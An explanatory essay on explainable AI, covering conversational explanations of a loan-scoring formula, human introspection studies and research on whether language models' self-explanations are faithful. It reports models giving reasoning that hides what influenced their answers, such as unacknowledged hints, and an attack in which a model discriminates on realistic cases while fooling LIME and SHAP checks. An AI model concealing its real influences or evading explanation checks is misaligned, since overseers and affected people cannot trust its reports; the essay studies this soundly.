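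The explainer keeps an estimate of what the explainee understands now and a goal for what they should understand. After each turn, the explainer compares the two and chooses what to say next to reduce the difference. Suppose the officer wants Ana to know all three changes that would have got her the loan, but Ana's replies suggest she thinks only the missed payment mattered. The officer should then bring up her income. If Ana says she only wants to dispute the missed payment, the officer has to change the goal.

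There is good evidence that monitoring helps people carry out a task together. Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych found that pairs who couldn't monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But their participants gave and followed building instructions, and there are far fewer studies of explanations. Supporters of co-construction still consider it an open question which signals show an explainer that someone has understood. Software that communicates by text has even less evidence of understanding, because "ok" can mean "I understand", "I agree" or "please stop".

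### How doctors explain their judgements

Berman wanted to find out what software would need to do to explain predictions the way people explain judgements. His first study covered 130 utterances from 12 conversations about medical judgements. Four of the conversations were consultations in Norway, two came from a Swedish medical textbook, and six were between American anaesthetists during brain surgery. He rewrote each conversation as if the explainer were a computer, which forced him to work out what information the computer would need at every turn.

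Listeners rarely asked for an explanation. Doctors usually explained a judgement when they gave it. For example, one doctor suggested a new antidepressant because the patient had taken the old one for over two months, at an increased dose, without any effect.

They also worded the facts differently for different listeners. One anaesthetist told another that a patient's blood pressure was 177, and left the colleague to recognise that this was high. A doctor who wanted to X-ray a patient's lungs told her that the oxygen in her blood was "a bit lower than one would expect", and said it was 93% only when she asked. The vague version was probably more informative for the patient, because she could tell from it that her oxygen level was a bad sign.

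Berman describes these explanations with terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The datum is the particular fact behind a claim, and the warrant is the general rule that connects the two. The low oxygen level is a datum, and the warrant would be something like "low oxygen can mean that there is something wrong with the lungs". The speakers consistently gave one and left out the other. An argument with a part left unsaid is called an enthymeme, and it works only if the listener can supply the missing part.

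The X-ray patient couldn't quite do so, and asked what low oxygen might be a sign of. The doctor had gone straight from the oxygen level to the X-ray without mentioning that her lungs might be diseased. Berman suspects the doctor left this out to avoid frightening her.

In one of the textbook conversations, the doctor starts with the evidence, and the patient has to ask for each conclusion. The doctor reports that a sample showed "cellular changes". The patient asks what that means, and the doctor says it is a tumour. The patient then asks whether it is cancer, and the doctor says it is.

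Twelve conversations are a small basis for a theory. Berman found the Norwegian ones by searching for the word "why", so he would have missed explanations in consultations where nobody used it. The textbook shows how its authors think doctors should talk. Nobody can check whether the grounds the doctors stated were the ones that had convinced them.

### Explaining someone else's personality score

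Berman's second study solved the last of these problems by having a simple model make the judgements. The 74 participants each rated ten pieces of music, and the model estimated five personality traits from the ratings. Berman then paired participants in an online chat. One person in each pair could see charts of their partner's results and of how the model had calculated them. The partner saw only the chat window and had to ask about the results.

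This produced 35 chats, but only nine dealt with the basis of a prediction. In the others, people discussed topics such as what the traits meant or whether they agreed with the results. Those who did explain a prediction used several strategies, all of which the loan officer could copy.

| Strategy | In the chats | For Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Name the source | The result comes from your ratings of the music | "The score comes from your application." |
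| List the factors | Extraversion was based on danceable music, happy or sad music and so on | "We looked at your income, payments and time in the job." |
| Recite the sum | A score for each preference, followed by the total | "3.4 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 3.0" |
| Argue from a fact | You don't prefer high-energy, loud music | "Your income is relatively low." |

The first two answers are true but give the listener very little information, like the Swedish employment service's list of factors. Reciting the sum sounds more rigorous, but the explainer who tried it quoted four scores that add up to 8.1 and gave the total as 5, perhaps because the chart's scale stopped there. Berman's examples of these three strategies all come from a single chat, so we can't tell how common the strategies are.

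Like the doctors, the explainer argued from a fact, mentioning a preference without saying that the model associates that preference with the trait. Listeners reacted with phrases such as "ok, I see" only after the more informative kinds of explanation. Even then, a listener who replied that something "sounds about right" may just have been agreeing about their taste in music.

Most of the stated reasons matched the model, but some explainers added their own. One asked whether the listener disliked death metal, heard that they liked it slightly, and said this explained their slightly negative score for neuroticism, although the model had no input for death metal. Another thought that disliking a singer's growling might be a sign of neuroticism or of its opposite. The first explainer also explained a high score for openness by saying that open people are imaginative and creative, but the model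 hadn't assessed imagination.

Neither explainer had an obvious motive to deceive. They wanted to give an answer, but the charts didn't contain one. A loan officer who can't see the formula is in the same position when Ana asks why she was refused a loan.

Other participants handled the problem better. When a listener asked whether disliking death metal had affected the result, one explainer replied that they could see only what the answers added up to, not the individual ratings. The listener said this made things much clearer. Berman concludes that software should say when it has no answer, because this also teaches the user something about the model. He also thinks it should correct false assumptions, as an explainer did when someone with a score of −1.2 asked why they were neurotic.

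### Leaving the rule unsaid without misleading

Berman then worked out how software can argue from a fact so that the listener infers the right rule. His method is for generalised linear models, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total into a prediction. Ana's formula is a very simple example. The software first calculates how much each input contributed compared with a reference case:

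contribution = weight × (person's value − reference value)

The software picks the inputs that pushed the result in the direction it has to explain, and describes each as relatively high or low. Ana's income contributed −0.8 compared with that of the earlier reference applicant, who earned 42 thousand, so the software can tell her that her relatively low income counted against her.

Ana will assume that the formula favours higher incomes, and Berman proves that this kind of inference is always correct in such models. Her income is below the reference value, so the difference in brackets is negative. The contribution is also negative, because otherwise the software wouldn't have mentioned her income as a reason for the refusal. The weight must therefore be positive, so more income always raises the score.

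Conversely, if the only reason the software gives Ana for her refusal is that the formula assigns higher scores to higher incomes, she can correctly infer that her income is below the reference value.

The reference case affects the wording but not the rule. Ana's three years in the job count against her when compared with the reference applicant's five, because they are short, but count in her favour when compared with Carla's two, because they are long. In both cases Ana will infer that a longer time in the job is better.

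The proof requires each numerical input to push the prediction in one direction, whatever the other inputs are. The bank that adds up digits fails this requirement, and so may a neural network or a random forest. Such a model might treat mild back pain as a good sign for most patients and a bad sign for some. An explanation that mentions "relatively mild back pain" would then suggest a rule the model doesn't follow.

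Even for suitable models, the method can't express that a value is only slightly high. It also works less well for categories, since a patient who hears that treatment at a university hospital counts against them doesn't learn whether a public or a private clinic would be better. The inferred rule also describes only the model. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, training can give one of them a weight that runs opposite to the real pattern. Berman therefore prefers "the model associates milder back pain with a better result" to a plain statement about patients.

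### What the surgeons made of it

Swedish spine clinics use a tool that predicts how patients will fare after an operation. Berman built his method into a prototype of a new version. Four orthopaedic surgeons, one of whom collaborated on the research, tried it and had to imagine a patient asking why the computer had estimated a particular chance of success.

One surgeon who shared his answer told the imaginary patient that the chance of being satisfied was 76%, 10% worse than for an average patient, and gave long-lasting back pain, other illnesses and age among the reasons. His explanation matched what the model had done, and he put "relatively long duration" into his own words without changing the direction.

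Two surgeons weren't sure how to explain that the prediction came from historical data. One asked whether they could say it was based on patients who had answered the questionnaire similarly. That would be wrong, because the model applies weights learned from all patients with the diagnosis and doesn't select similar ones. The explanations showed the surgeons which facts counted, but apparently not what kind of calculation the model did with them.

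The surgeon also asked whether satisfaction really rises or falls steadily with age, or follows a curve. Berman checked the data and found a slight curve that peaks at around 35. The surgeon had understood the model well enough to spot a simplification in it, which is probably the workshop's most encouraging result. But only one answer was recorded and no patients took part, so it is too early to say how well surgeons in general would use such explanations, or what their patients would think of them.

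### Software that takes follow-up questions

Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach presented a system in 2018 that could explain why a decision tree had refused a loan. It told the applicant what income would have been enough, for example, and suggested another change that would have secured the loan whenever they asked for one. TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2023, answers typed questions about a model's predictions. It can rank the inputs by importance, but Berman points out that it may rank back pain first without indicating whether the pain was severe or mild.

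Some systems also draw on knowledge from outside the model. If a user asks why the length of a loan matters, the system might reply that lenders are more comfortable with short loans because they are more likely to be repaid. This is sensible, but it isn't necessarily why the model gives short loans a better score. The software is doing what the participant did with death metal. Berman thinks a system could offer such an answer as long as it makes clear that the answer doesn't come from the model.

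Another difficulty is correcting a false assumption in a question, such as the idea that the model used Ana's savings. A review of ten conversational systems by Dimitry Mindlin and colleagues found none that could do this. In 2025, Berman and Staffan Larsson compared three systems and found one that could, but it was an earlier version of Berman's own system.

Developers can now put a language model between the user and the model that makes the predictions. Ana can ask her question in her own words, and the language model turns it into a calculation for the scoring model to carry out. If she asks about an income of 40 thousand, the answer should come from running the formula, which gives 4.0 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 3.6, still a refusal. But the language model might answer from its general knowledge of loans instead, and Ana couldn't tell the difference from the wording. The lender could check the answer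 against the formula, which isn't possible in the same way when a language model explains its own output.

### When conversation helped

Conversation seems to help most when the alternative is a dashboard, a screen of charts about the model. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) found that people who could ask questions understood the AI system better, and trusted it more, than people who had a dashboard. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) gives a plausible reason. Someone with a clinical question has to work out which chart would answer it, and users without training in machine learning often end up just looking at the charts.

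*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. The 42 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data, which made mistakes such as predicting more rentals in very strong wind. Everyone saw charts of how each input affected the prediction. Half could also question a language-model assistant that had access to the prediction model, while the others had written answers to common questions.

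The participants practised on 16 cases and learned the correct figure after each. Then they made new predictions without the assistant or the written answers, and took a test on how the model worked and where it went wrong.

| Measure | Assistant | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Model errors identified | 34% | 31% |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |

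None of the differences was statistically significant. Both groups beat the model, whose average error was 120.6, but this may have been because of the feedback or their own sense of when people cycle. Every group had some assistance, so the experiment can't show whether either kind helped. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change the result much, but with only 42 people they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

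The researchers suggest that participants may not have used the assistant enough, or that the charts were already clear. The written answers were also a strong alternative, because the researchers had based them partly on questions people asked in a pretest. If a lender knows what most refused applicants ask, a good page of answers might serve them as well as a chatbot, though a conversation has more to offer someone whose question isn't on the page.

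The fact that people like conversation is weak evidence that they need it. In an interview study by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, decision-makers strongly preferred the idea of a free-flowing dialogue to a fixed explanation, but the interviews did not test what they had learned. The extra trust that He and Aishwarya measured is no better evidence, because users in both of their groups relied on the AI too much, and a more fluent assistant based on a language model made this worse.

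## When a language model explains itself

When a language model makes a decision and then writes its own explanation, we have no readable formula to check the explanation against. We have the same problem with people. We usually take their word for why they did something, and psychologists have spent decades studying how reliable such explanations are.

### Reasons that didn't move anyone

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't report what influenced them. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

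People also overlooked influences that they remembered. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. The word pairs raised the frequency of related answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as the reason for an answer. Instead they said things like "My mother uses Tide", which may have been true without being the reason they thought of it.

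Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. If they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the swinging cord had helped them. Some people had first watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be a useless hint. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord hadn't. So even the people who gave the right explanation may only have been guessing.

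These studies compare groups, so they can't show that position influenced any particular shopper. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives a false reason. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when those they identified afterwards are included.

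Some participants justified the choice by features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had chosen, for example by praising her smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. Of the participants who never noticed a swap, 84% believed they would have noticed one.

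The researchers called this effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) demonstrated it again with the taste of jam and the smell of tea. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would spot the swaps if told to look for them. But in a later thesis from the same university, Vogel reports that people miss false feedback about their choices even when told to detect it.

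### How much people do know

These results don't show that people generally lack access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study didn't test introspection, because people introspect the process of deciding, not its psychological causes. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers may hold off on the first items they see and favour later ones. A shopper might then accurately report, "I looked at them all and liked the last pair best," without knowing that the order had produced the preference. This argument defends introspection, but it doesn't help anyone find out what a decision depended on.

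Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013). For one of the three swapped choices, the interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall how they had looked at and compared the faces before turning over the photograph. Students detected 80% of the swaps after such an interview and 33% without one. People evidently remember more about a choice than they use when simply asked why they made it. However, the interviewer knew which photographs were swapped, and a student could remember a face without knowing what made them prefer it.

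*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for self-knowledge. Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, which differed in nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.57 in a third study, about films.

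Around half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had used a shortcut. They still described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen all those choices and could earn money for accuracy. So the participants probably weren't just inferring their preferences from their behaviour, as an observer must.

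These findings may differ because most people consider size a good reason to choose a home, but nobody considers being on the right a good reason to choose a pair of stockings. People may report fairly well on considerations they set out to weigh, but badly on influences they didn't notice or wouldn't accept as reasons. An officer who judged Ana's application herself might know that she cared more about income than time in the job, but not that Ana's accent had influenced her.

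### Before the answer or after it

A language model uses everything it has already written as input for the next fragment of text, so an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads applications. If the model writes "modest income and a missed payment, so too risky" and then "refuse", the reasoning can influence the decision. If it writes "refuse" and explains itself only when Ana asks, the explanation comes too late to affect the decision.

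Even when the model writes its reasoning before its decision, the decision may not depend on that reasoning, because the model might refuse Ana whatever it writes. Researchers test for this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, and checking whether the answer changes. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, distinguish whether a decision depends on the written reasoning from whether an explanation reflects what the decision depended on. For example, Ana's address might lead the model to write a pessimistic assessment of her income, which then leads it to refuse her. The decision then depends on the written reasoning, but the reasoning conceals the role of the address.

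Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that asking a model to explain its predictions affects their accuracy. So a model that has to write its reasons first may decide some applications differently from one that only gives a decision.

In a well-known example of a language model explaining itself falsely, Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59. Anthropic researchers traced the calculation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One part of the network estimated the total, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the one and then add the tens.

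Like "My mother uses Tide", this explanation may be correct, since carrying the one does give 95, but it doesn't describe how Claude got the answer. Claude learned from human writing, which contains many descriptions of carrying the one and presumably none of Claude's internal method. It could learn to add and to describe addition without the description matching what it did. The false account does little harm here because anyone can check the sum, but Ana can't check a loan decision so easily.

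### Influences that models leave out

Other researchers have looked for unfaithful explanations without examining the network. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A). Biases of this kind lowered their accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 tasks. The models' written reasoning gave arguments about the subject for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

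Both models are long out of date, but researchers still run similar experiments. In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length in writing before they answer. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A), and looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

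These experiments are examples of a more general test, in which researchers change one detail of the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the detail. In an example from Cheah and colleagues, the researchers tell a model that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and ask why. The model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers add that Jordan did this "secretly", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

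The lender could do the same by adding Ana's neighbourhood to her application.

| | Explanation mentions the neighbourhood | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision changes** | Faithful | Conceals an influence |
| **Decision stays the same** | Reports an influence that made no difference | Faithful |

To get one score for a model, Cheah and colleagues repeat the test on many inputs and calculate the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose a lender tries 100 added details, of which 20 change the decision. The explanations mention 15 of those 20, and 8 of the 80 that made no difference. The correlation is then

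(15 × 72 − 5 × 8) ÷ √(20 × 80 × 23 × 77) ≈ 0.62

A model that mentioned every detail would reveal all 20 influences, but it would score zero because its explanations wouldn't distinguish the details that mattered from those that didn't. A test that counts only the influential details, as the hint experiments did, would give this model a perfect score.

The newest results on this measure are no more encouraging than the older ones. Cheah and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B scored close to zero before any special training. These are small models, so the result doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would score.

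Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind suit language models. A model can give different answers to the same input, and even removing a comma can change the answer. If the lender's model refuses Ana after someone adds her neighbourhood, any extra sentence might have had the same effect. In that case, leaving the neighbourhood out of the explanation doesn't conceal a prejudice. Cheah and colleagues partly addressed this by switching off the randomness in the models' answers and keeping only additions that read naturally. The lender could also add a few irrelevant sentences for comparison. But the test can't reveal the influence of a detail that nobody thinks to change.

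### Training models to explain themselves truthfully

The same test can also be used to train models. Cheah and colleagues first trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular detail had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66. But when the models explained their decisions freely, they still didn't mention the details they could now identify.

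The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its explanation mentioned an added detail that had influenced its answer or left out one that hadn't. The correlation for free explanations rose to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a set of questions the models hadn't trained on. A model could have earned the reward by ignoring the added details and never mentioning them, but then its correlation would have been zero. The researchers found no sign that the models were copying out large parts of the question to earn the reward.

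The models were much worse at disclosing kinds of influence they hadn't been trained to report. After training on the influence of random added words, Llama did somewhat better than chance at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but Qwen did not. Neither model did better than chance when trained on stated opinions and tested on added words. This is a serious limitation, because a lender would most like to discover influences that it hasn't thought of and trained the model to report.

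A model may also change while it is trained to explain itself, which would make the explanations it is taught out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer would change if a hint were removed. They took the correct responses from the model's behaviour before training. Suppose the original model answered (A) with the hint and (B) without it. It would learn to say that removing the hint would change its answer. But by the end of training it might answer (B) either way, which would make that explanation false.

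The trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than the old behaviour described in its training data, even though nobody had given it examples of the new behaviour. Where the two behaviours differed, it described the new one 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements about people's stories, and 63% on whether it would refuse a request.

This worked only if the researchers also penalised the model for straying too far from its original answers. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The penalised model's answers and explanations seemed to share internal workings. When the researchers copied activity from one question into another, the changes in its answer and in its explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model without the penalty.

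Guo and colleagues' result is good evidence that a model's explanations can do more than repeat its training examples. But their model was answering a direct question about one hint, and Cheah and colleagues found that this ability doesn't automatically carry over to open-ended explanations.

### Accurate reports that nobody trained for

Models sometimes become better at describing themselves without training on descriptions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, showed that language models can accurately report numerical weights behind certain decisions, and that training improves these reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, investigated how this ability arises.

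The researchers trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. For one of them, Gregor Samsa, it chose between washing machines that differed in five attributes, including noise and price. Each character's preferences were five random weights, similar to those in Ana's formula. The training data contained the characters' choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the model how heavily it would weigh each attribute. The model couldn't work out the weights by common sense because they were random, and it couldn't look back at its earlier choices.

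| Point in training | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between choices and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Early in training, the model made the right choices most of the time but couldn't accurately report what they depended on. By step 3,000 its choices were only slightly better, but its reports had become accurate. A correlation of 0.83 looks similar to what Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The tasks differ, though, because those people were describing choices they had just made, based on their own preferences.

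A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. Atkinson and colleagues think that the early version stored the preferences in layers that came too late for the parts of the network that could put them into words to use them. The later version stored them about five or six layers earlier. They tested the idea on a smaller model that couldn't report its preferences accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, forcing it to store the preferences early, its reports became markedly more accurate.

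They also tested whether the accurate reports came from the same source as the decisions. A report can be accurate by coincidence, for example if a model learned separately how to choose and what to say about choosing. Using 32 pairs of models, they measured how much choosing and reporting relied on the same parts of the network. The average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. But the two groups overlapped, so low similarity is not strong evidence that a particular model's reports are false.

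The effect also depended on model size. Of the five Qwen3 models trained the same way, only the largest began to recover accurate reports. Two smaller ones ended up with negative scores, meaning their reports tended to be the reverse of what they did. The researchers couldn't explain this. The experiment also doesn't show that a model could report on decisions that aren't a simple weighted sum.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

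Morris and colleagues compared people with observers because an accurate self-description may only be a good guess. Researchers have made the same comparison for models, with mixed results. Atkinson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Felix Binder and others, who found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that behaviour. A 2025 study by Belinda Li and others found that a model needs less training data to learn to explain itself than to explain a different model.

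Siyuan Song and colleagues found less evidence of self-knowledge when they tested models' judgements about language. A model's reports matched its own behaviour better than they matched other models' behaviour, but this was largely because similar models behave alike. Reports from a near-copy would have matched the model's behaviour about as well. Guo and colleagues likewise found that explanations from a similar model in another family often worked as training examples.

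Ana doesn't need the model to have special access to itself, as long as its explanation is true. But whether it has that access matters to anyone who has to check the model. If a near-copy can predict what influenced a decision as well as the model that made it, the lender can ask the near-copy instead of relying on the model.

Some self-reports also change for reasons unrelated to the facts they seem to describe. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models that were at the frontier in late 2025 an impossible task in which a system rejected every submission. Each time the models used a tool, they had to rate how unpleasant their state was, from 1 to 7. According to its description, one tool reset their internal state and relieved strain, but it did nothing. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although none of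 the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had less effect on the ratings.

This shows that such reports are a poor guide to how a task is going. The reports could still be true, because the description of the tool might have changed whatever internal state the models were reporting, much as a placebo can make a person feel better. The ratings also weren't explanations of decisions, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model can report why it refused a loan.

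### Imitation or report

One interpretation of these findings is that self-explanations are learned imitations of how people give reasons, and that we should judge them by their usefulness. The other is that self-explanations can become real reports, in the sense that whatever produces the decision also produces the explanation. The two interpretations make different predictions, but neither requires settling whether a model has reasons of its own.

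| Test | If self-explanations are imitations | If they can become reports |
|---|---|---|
| The model has arbitrary preferences that nobody could guess | It describes typical preferences instead | It describes its own |
| Its behaviour changes after its explanations were written | It repeats the old explanations | Its explanations change too |
| A new kind of detail influences it | It mentions the detail only if people usually would | It mentions the detail whether or not people would |
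| A similar model has seen the same evidence | The similar model explains it equally well | It explains itself better |

Atkinson and colleagues' result supports the second view on the first test, and Guo and colleagues' result supports it on the second. Results on the third test mostly go against it, and the fourth remains unsettled. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is what the imitation view would predict, but nobody had trained Claude to describe its arithmetic truthfully, so the example shows how a model may explain itself by default, not what training could achieve. Both views could be right about the same model if it reports some influences accurately and makes up the rest.

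Herrewijnen and colleagues come close to the first view. They doubt that language models have access to the processes behind their answers, and suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and let the doctor decide. The doctor can check this evidence against the patient's records, so it doesn't matter much whether it influenced the model's output.

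But a convincing argument isn't always useful. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models try to improve computer programs and explain why their changes should work. In one task, the models' success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanations, and in another it was 30 points lower. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader couldn't have told from the reasoning alone whether to trust the explanation or the change.

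Ana's case also differs from the doctor's because she wants to know what the lender's model did and has no independent way to find out. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they want usefulness to complement faithfulness, not replace it. So the lender should at least test a model's self-explanation before putting it in a refusal letter. If the explanation is that Ana's income was too low, for example, the lender can rerun the application with a higher income and see whether the decision changes.

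## Checking the explanation against the model

One way to check any explanation is to change one detail of the case and run the model again. This works whether a person, a formula or a language model produced the explanation. Such checks are necessary because an explanation can fit every output the model has given and still be false.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose a second lender's formula ignores missed payments and takes off a point for living in district P:

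score = 0.1 × income in thousands − 1.0 (if in district P) + 0.2 × years in job

Suppose also that in the lender's data everyone in district P has exactly one missed payment and nobody else has any. Then Ana and Carla live in district P, and Ben doesn't. The two formulas take a point off the same people, so each person in the data gets the same score from both.

"You missed a payment" is a convincing explanation of Ana's refusal under either formula, but it is false for the second. The table shows how each model would score her if her file were different.

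| Missed payments | District | Does this combination occur in the data? | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | P | Yes | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| None | P | No | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| One | Elsewhere | No | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| None | Elsewhere | Yes | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If the missed payment was a clerk's error and Ana gets it removed, the first lender will give her the loan. The second will refuse her again, and she still won't know that her address counted against her.

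In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation is plausible for both models and faithful only to the first. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns against asking people to judge faithfulness, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation that helps people do better at a task isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

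The same paper points out that many tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that cited the missed payment for the first lender and the address for the second would count as unfaithful because it explains identical outputs differently, even though it is right. The assumption is more plausible if "the same predictions" covers every possible input, including the two combinations that never occur. Even then, two programs can get the same answers by different steps, as Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 and the school method do.

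Joshi and colleagues compare this situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet will reveal the difference, but looking at the filings or weighing them won't.

### Removing inputs

If an input mattered, removing it should change the output. In the deletion test, researchers remove inputs in order of their supposed importance and measure how fast the model's score falls. In the insertion test, they start with none of the inputs, add them back in the same order and measure how fast the score rises.

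A model usually needs a value in every field, though, so removing an input means replacing it with something else. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier and found that the ranking under deletion depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. It also proved that the best method can change with the replacement even for a linear model, such as Ana's formula. Her income looks more important than her missed payments if each is set to zero in turn, because her score changes by 3.4 points for income and only 1.0 for missed payments. But income looks less important if a random amount between 0 and 1 is added to each in turn, because the score then changes by at most 0.1 for income and up to 1.0 for missed payments.

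Replacement also creates unnatural inputs. If a classifier's score falls when half of a picture is grey, the grey may have hidden something important, or the classifier may handle half-grey pictures badly. Picard and colleagues tested existing replacements and found none that both removed the information and kept the pictures natural, so they designed one that balanced the two better. The insertion test ranked the methods more consistently, but about 80% of its score came from highly unnatural pictures.

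Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to solve this with a test called ROAR. It removes the supposedly important inputs from all the data, trains a new model and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a later correction by other researchers, who filled in the gaps instead of retraining because the shape of the removed area could reveal the answer.

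Neither repair would help with district P. If an engineer deleted the missed payments and retrained the first model, the new model could use the address instead and be just as accurate, so missed payments would seem irrelevant. Filling the gap realistically would put the missed payment back, because everyone in district P has one. The two lenders' models differ only on combinations that never occur, so a test that avoids unnatural inputs can't distinguish them. Testing a formula on such combinations is safe because it does the same arithmetic on any file, but a neural network may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data.

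A dishonest lender could exploit the fact that LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attack in which Slack and colleagues trained a model that discriminated on realistic cases but not on the unrealistic ones these methods create, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

Developers can also aim for a good test result directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents an attribution method that optimises insertion and deletion scores. The researchers also used two kinds of replacement and some other measures, which was sensible, because a high score on a test a method was built to pass is weak evidence that its explanations are true.

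### Matching the model's answers

The usual test for a surrogate is fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the model's. As a surrogate for the second lender's model, the first lender's formula has 100% fidelity on the data but only 50% on the four combinations in the table. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless you know which inputs it was measured on. Testing with altered copies of Ana's file would reveal the mismatch, but only if the copies varied her address and her missed payments separately.

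In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) criticise fidelity in general because it shows only that an explanation reproduces the model's output.

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can make the suggested change to the input and rerun the model. "You would have got the loan with no missed payments" fails this test on the second model. "You would have got the loan with an income of 44 thousand" passes on both models, but it contains no information about the district. The test can confirm that a counterfactual is true, but not whether a more important one is missing.

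### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also build a case where they already know the right explanation. Bastings and colleagues put particular words into training texts as giveaways, confirmed that the trained model relied on them, and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words near the top.

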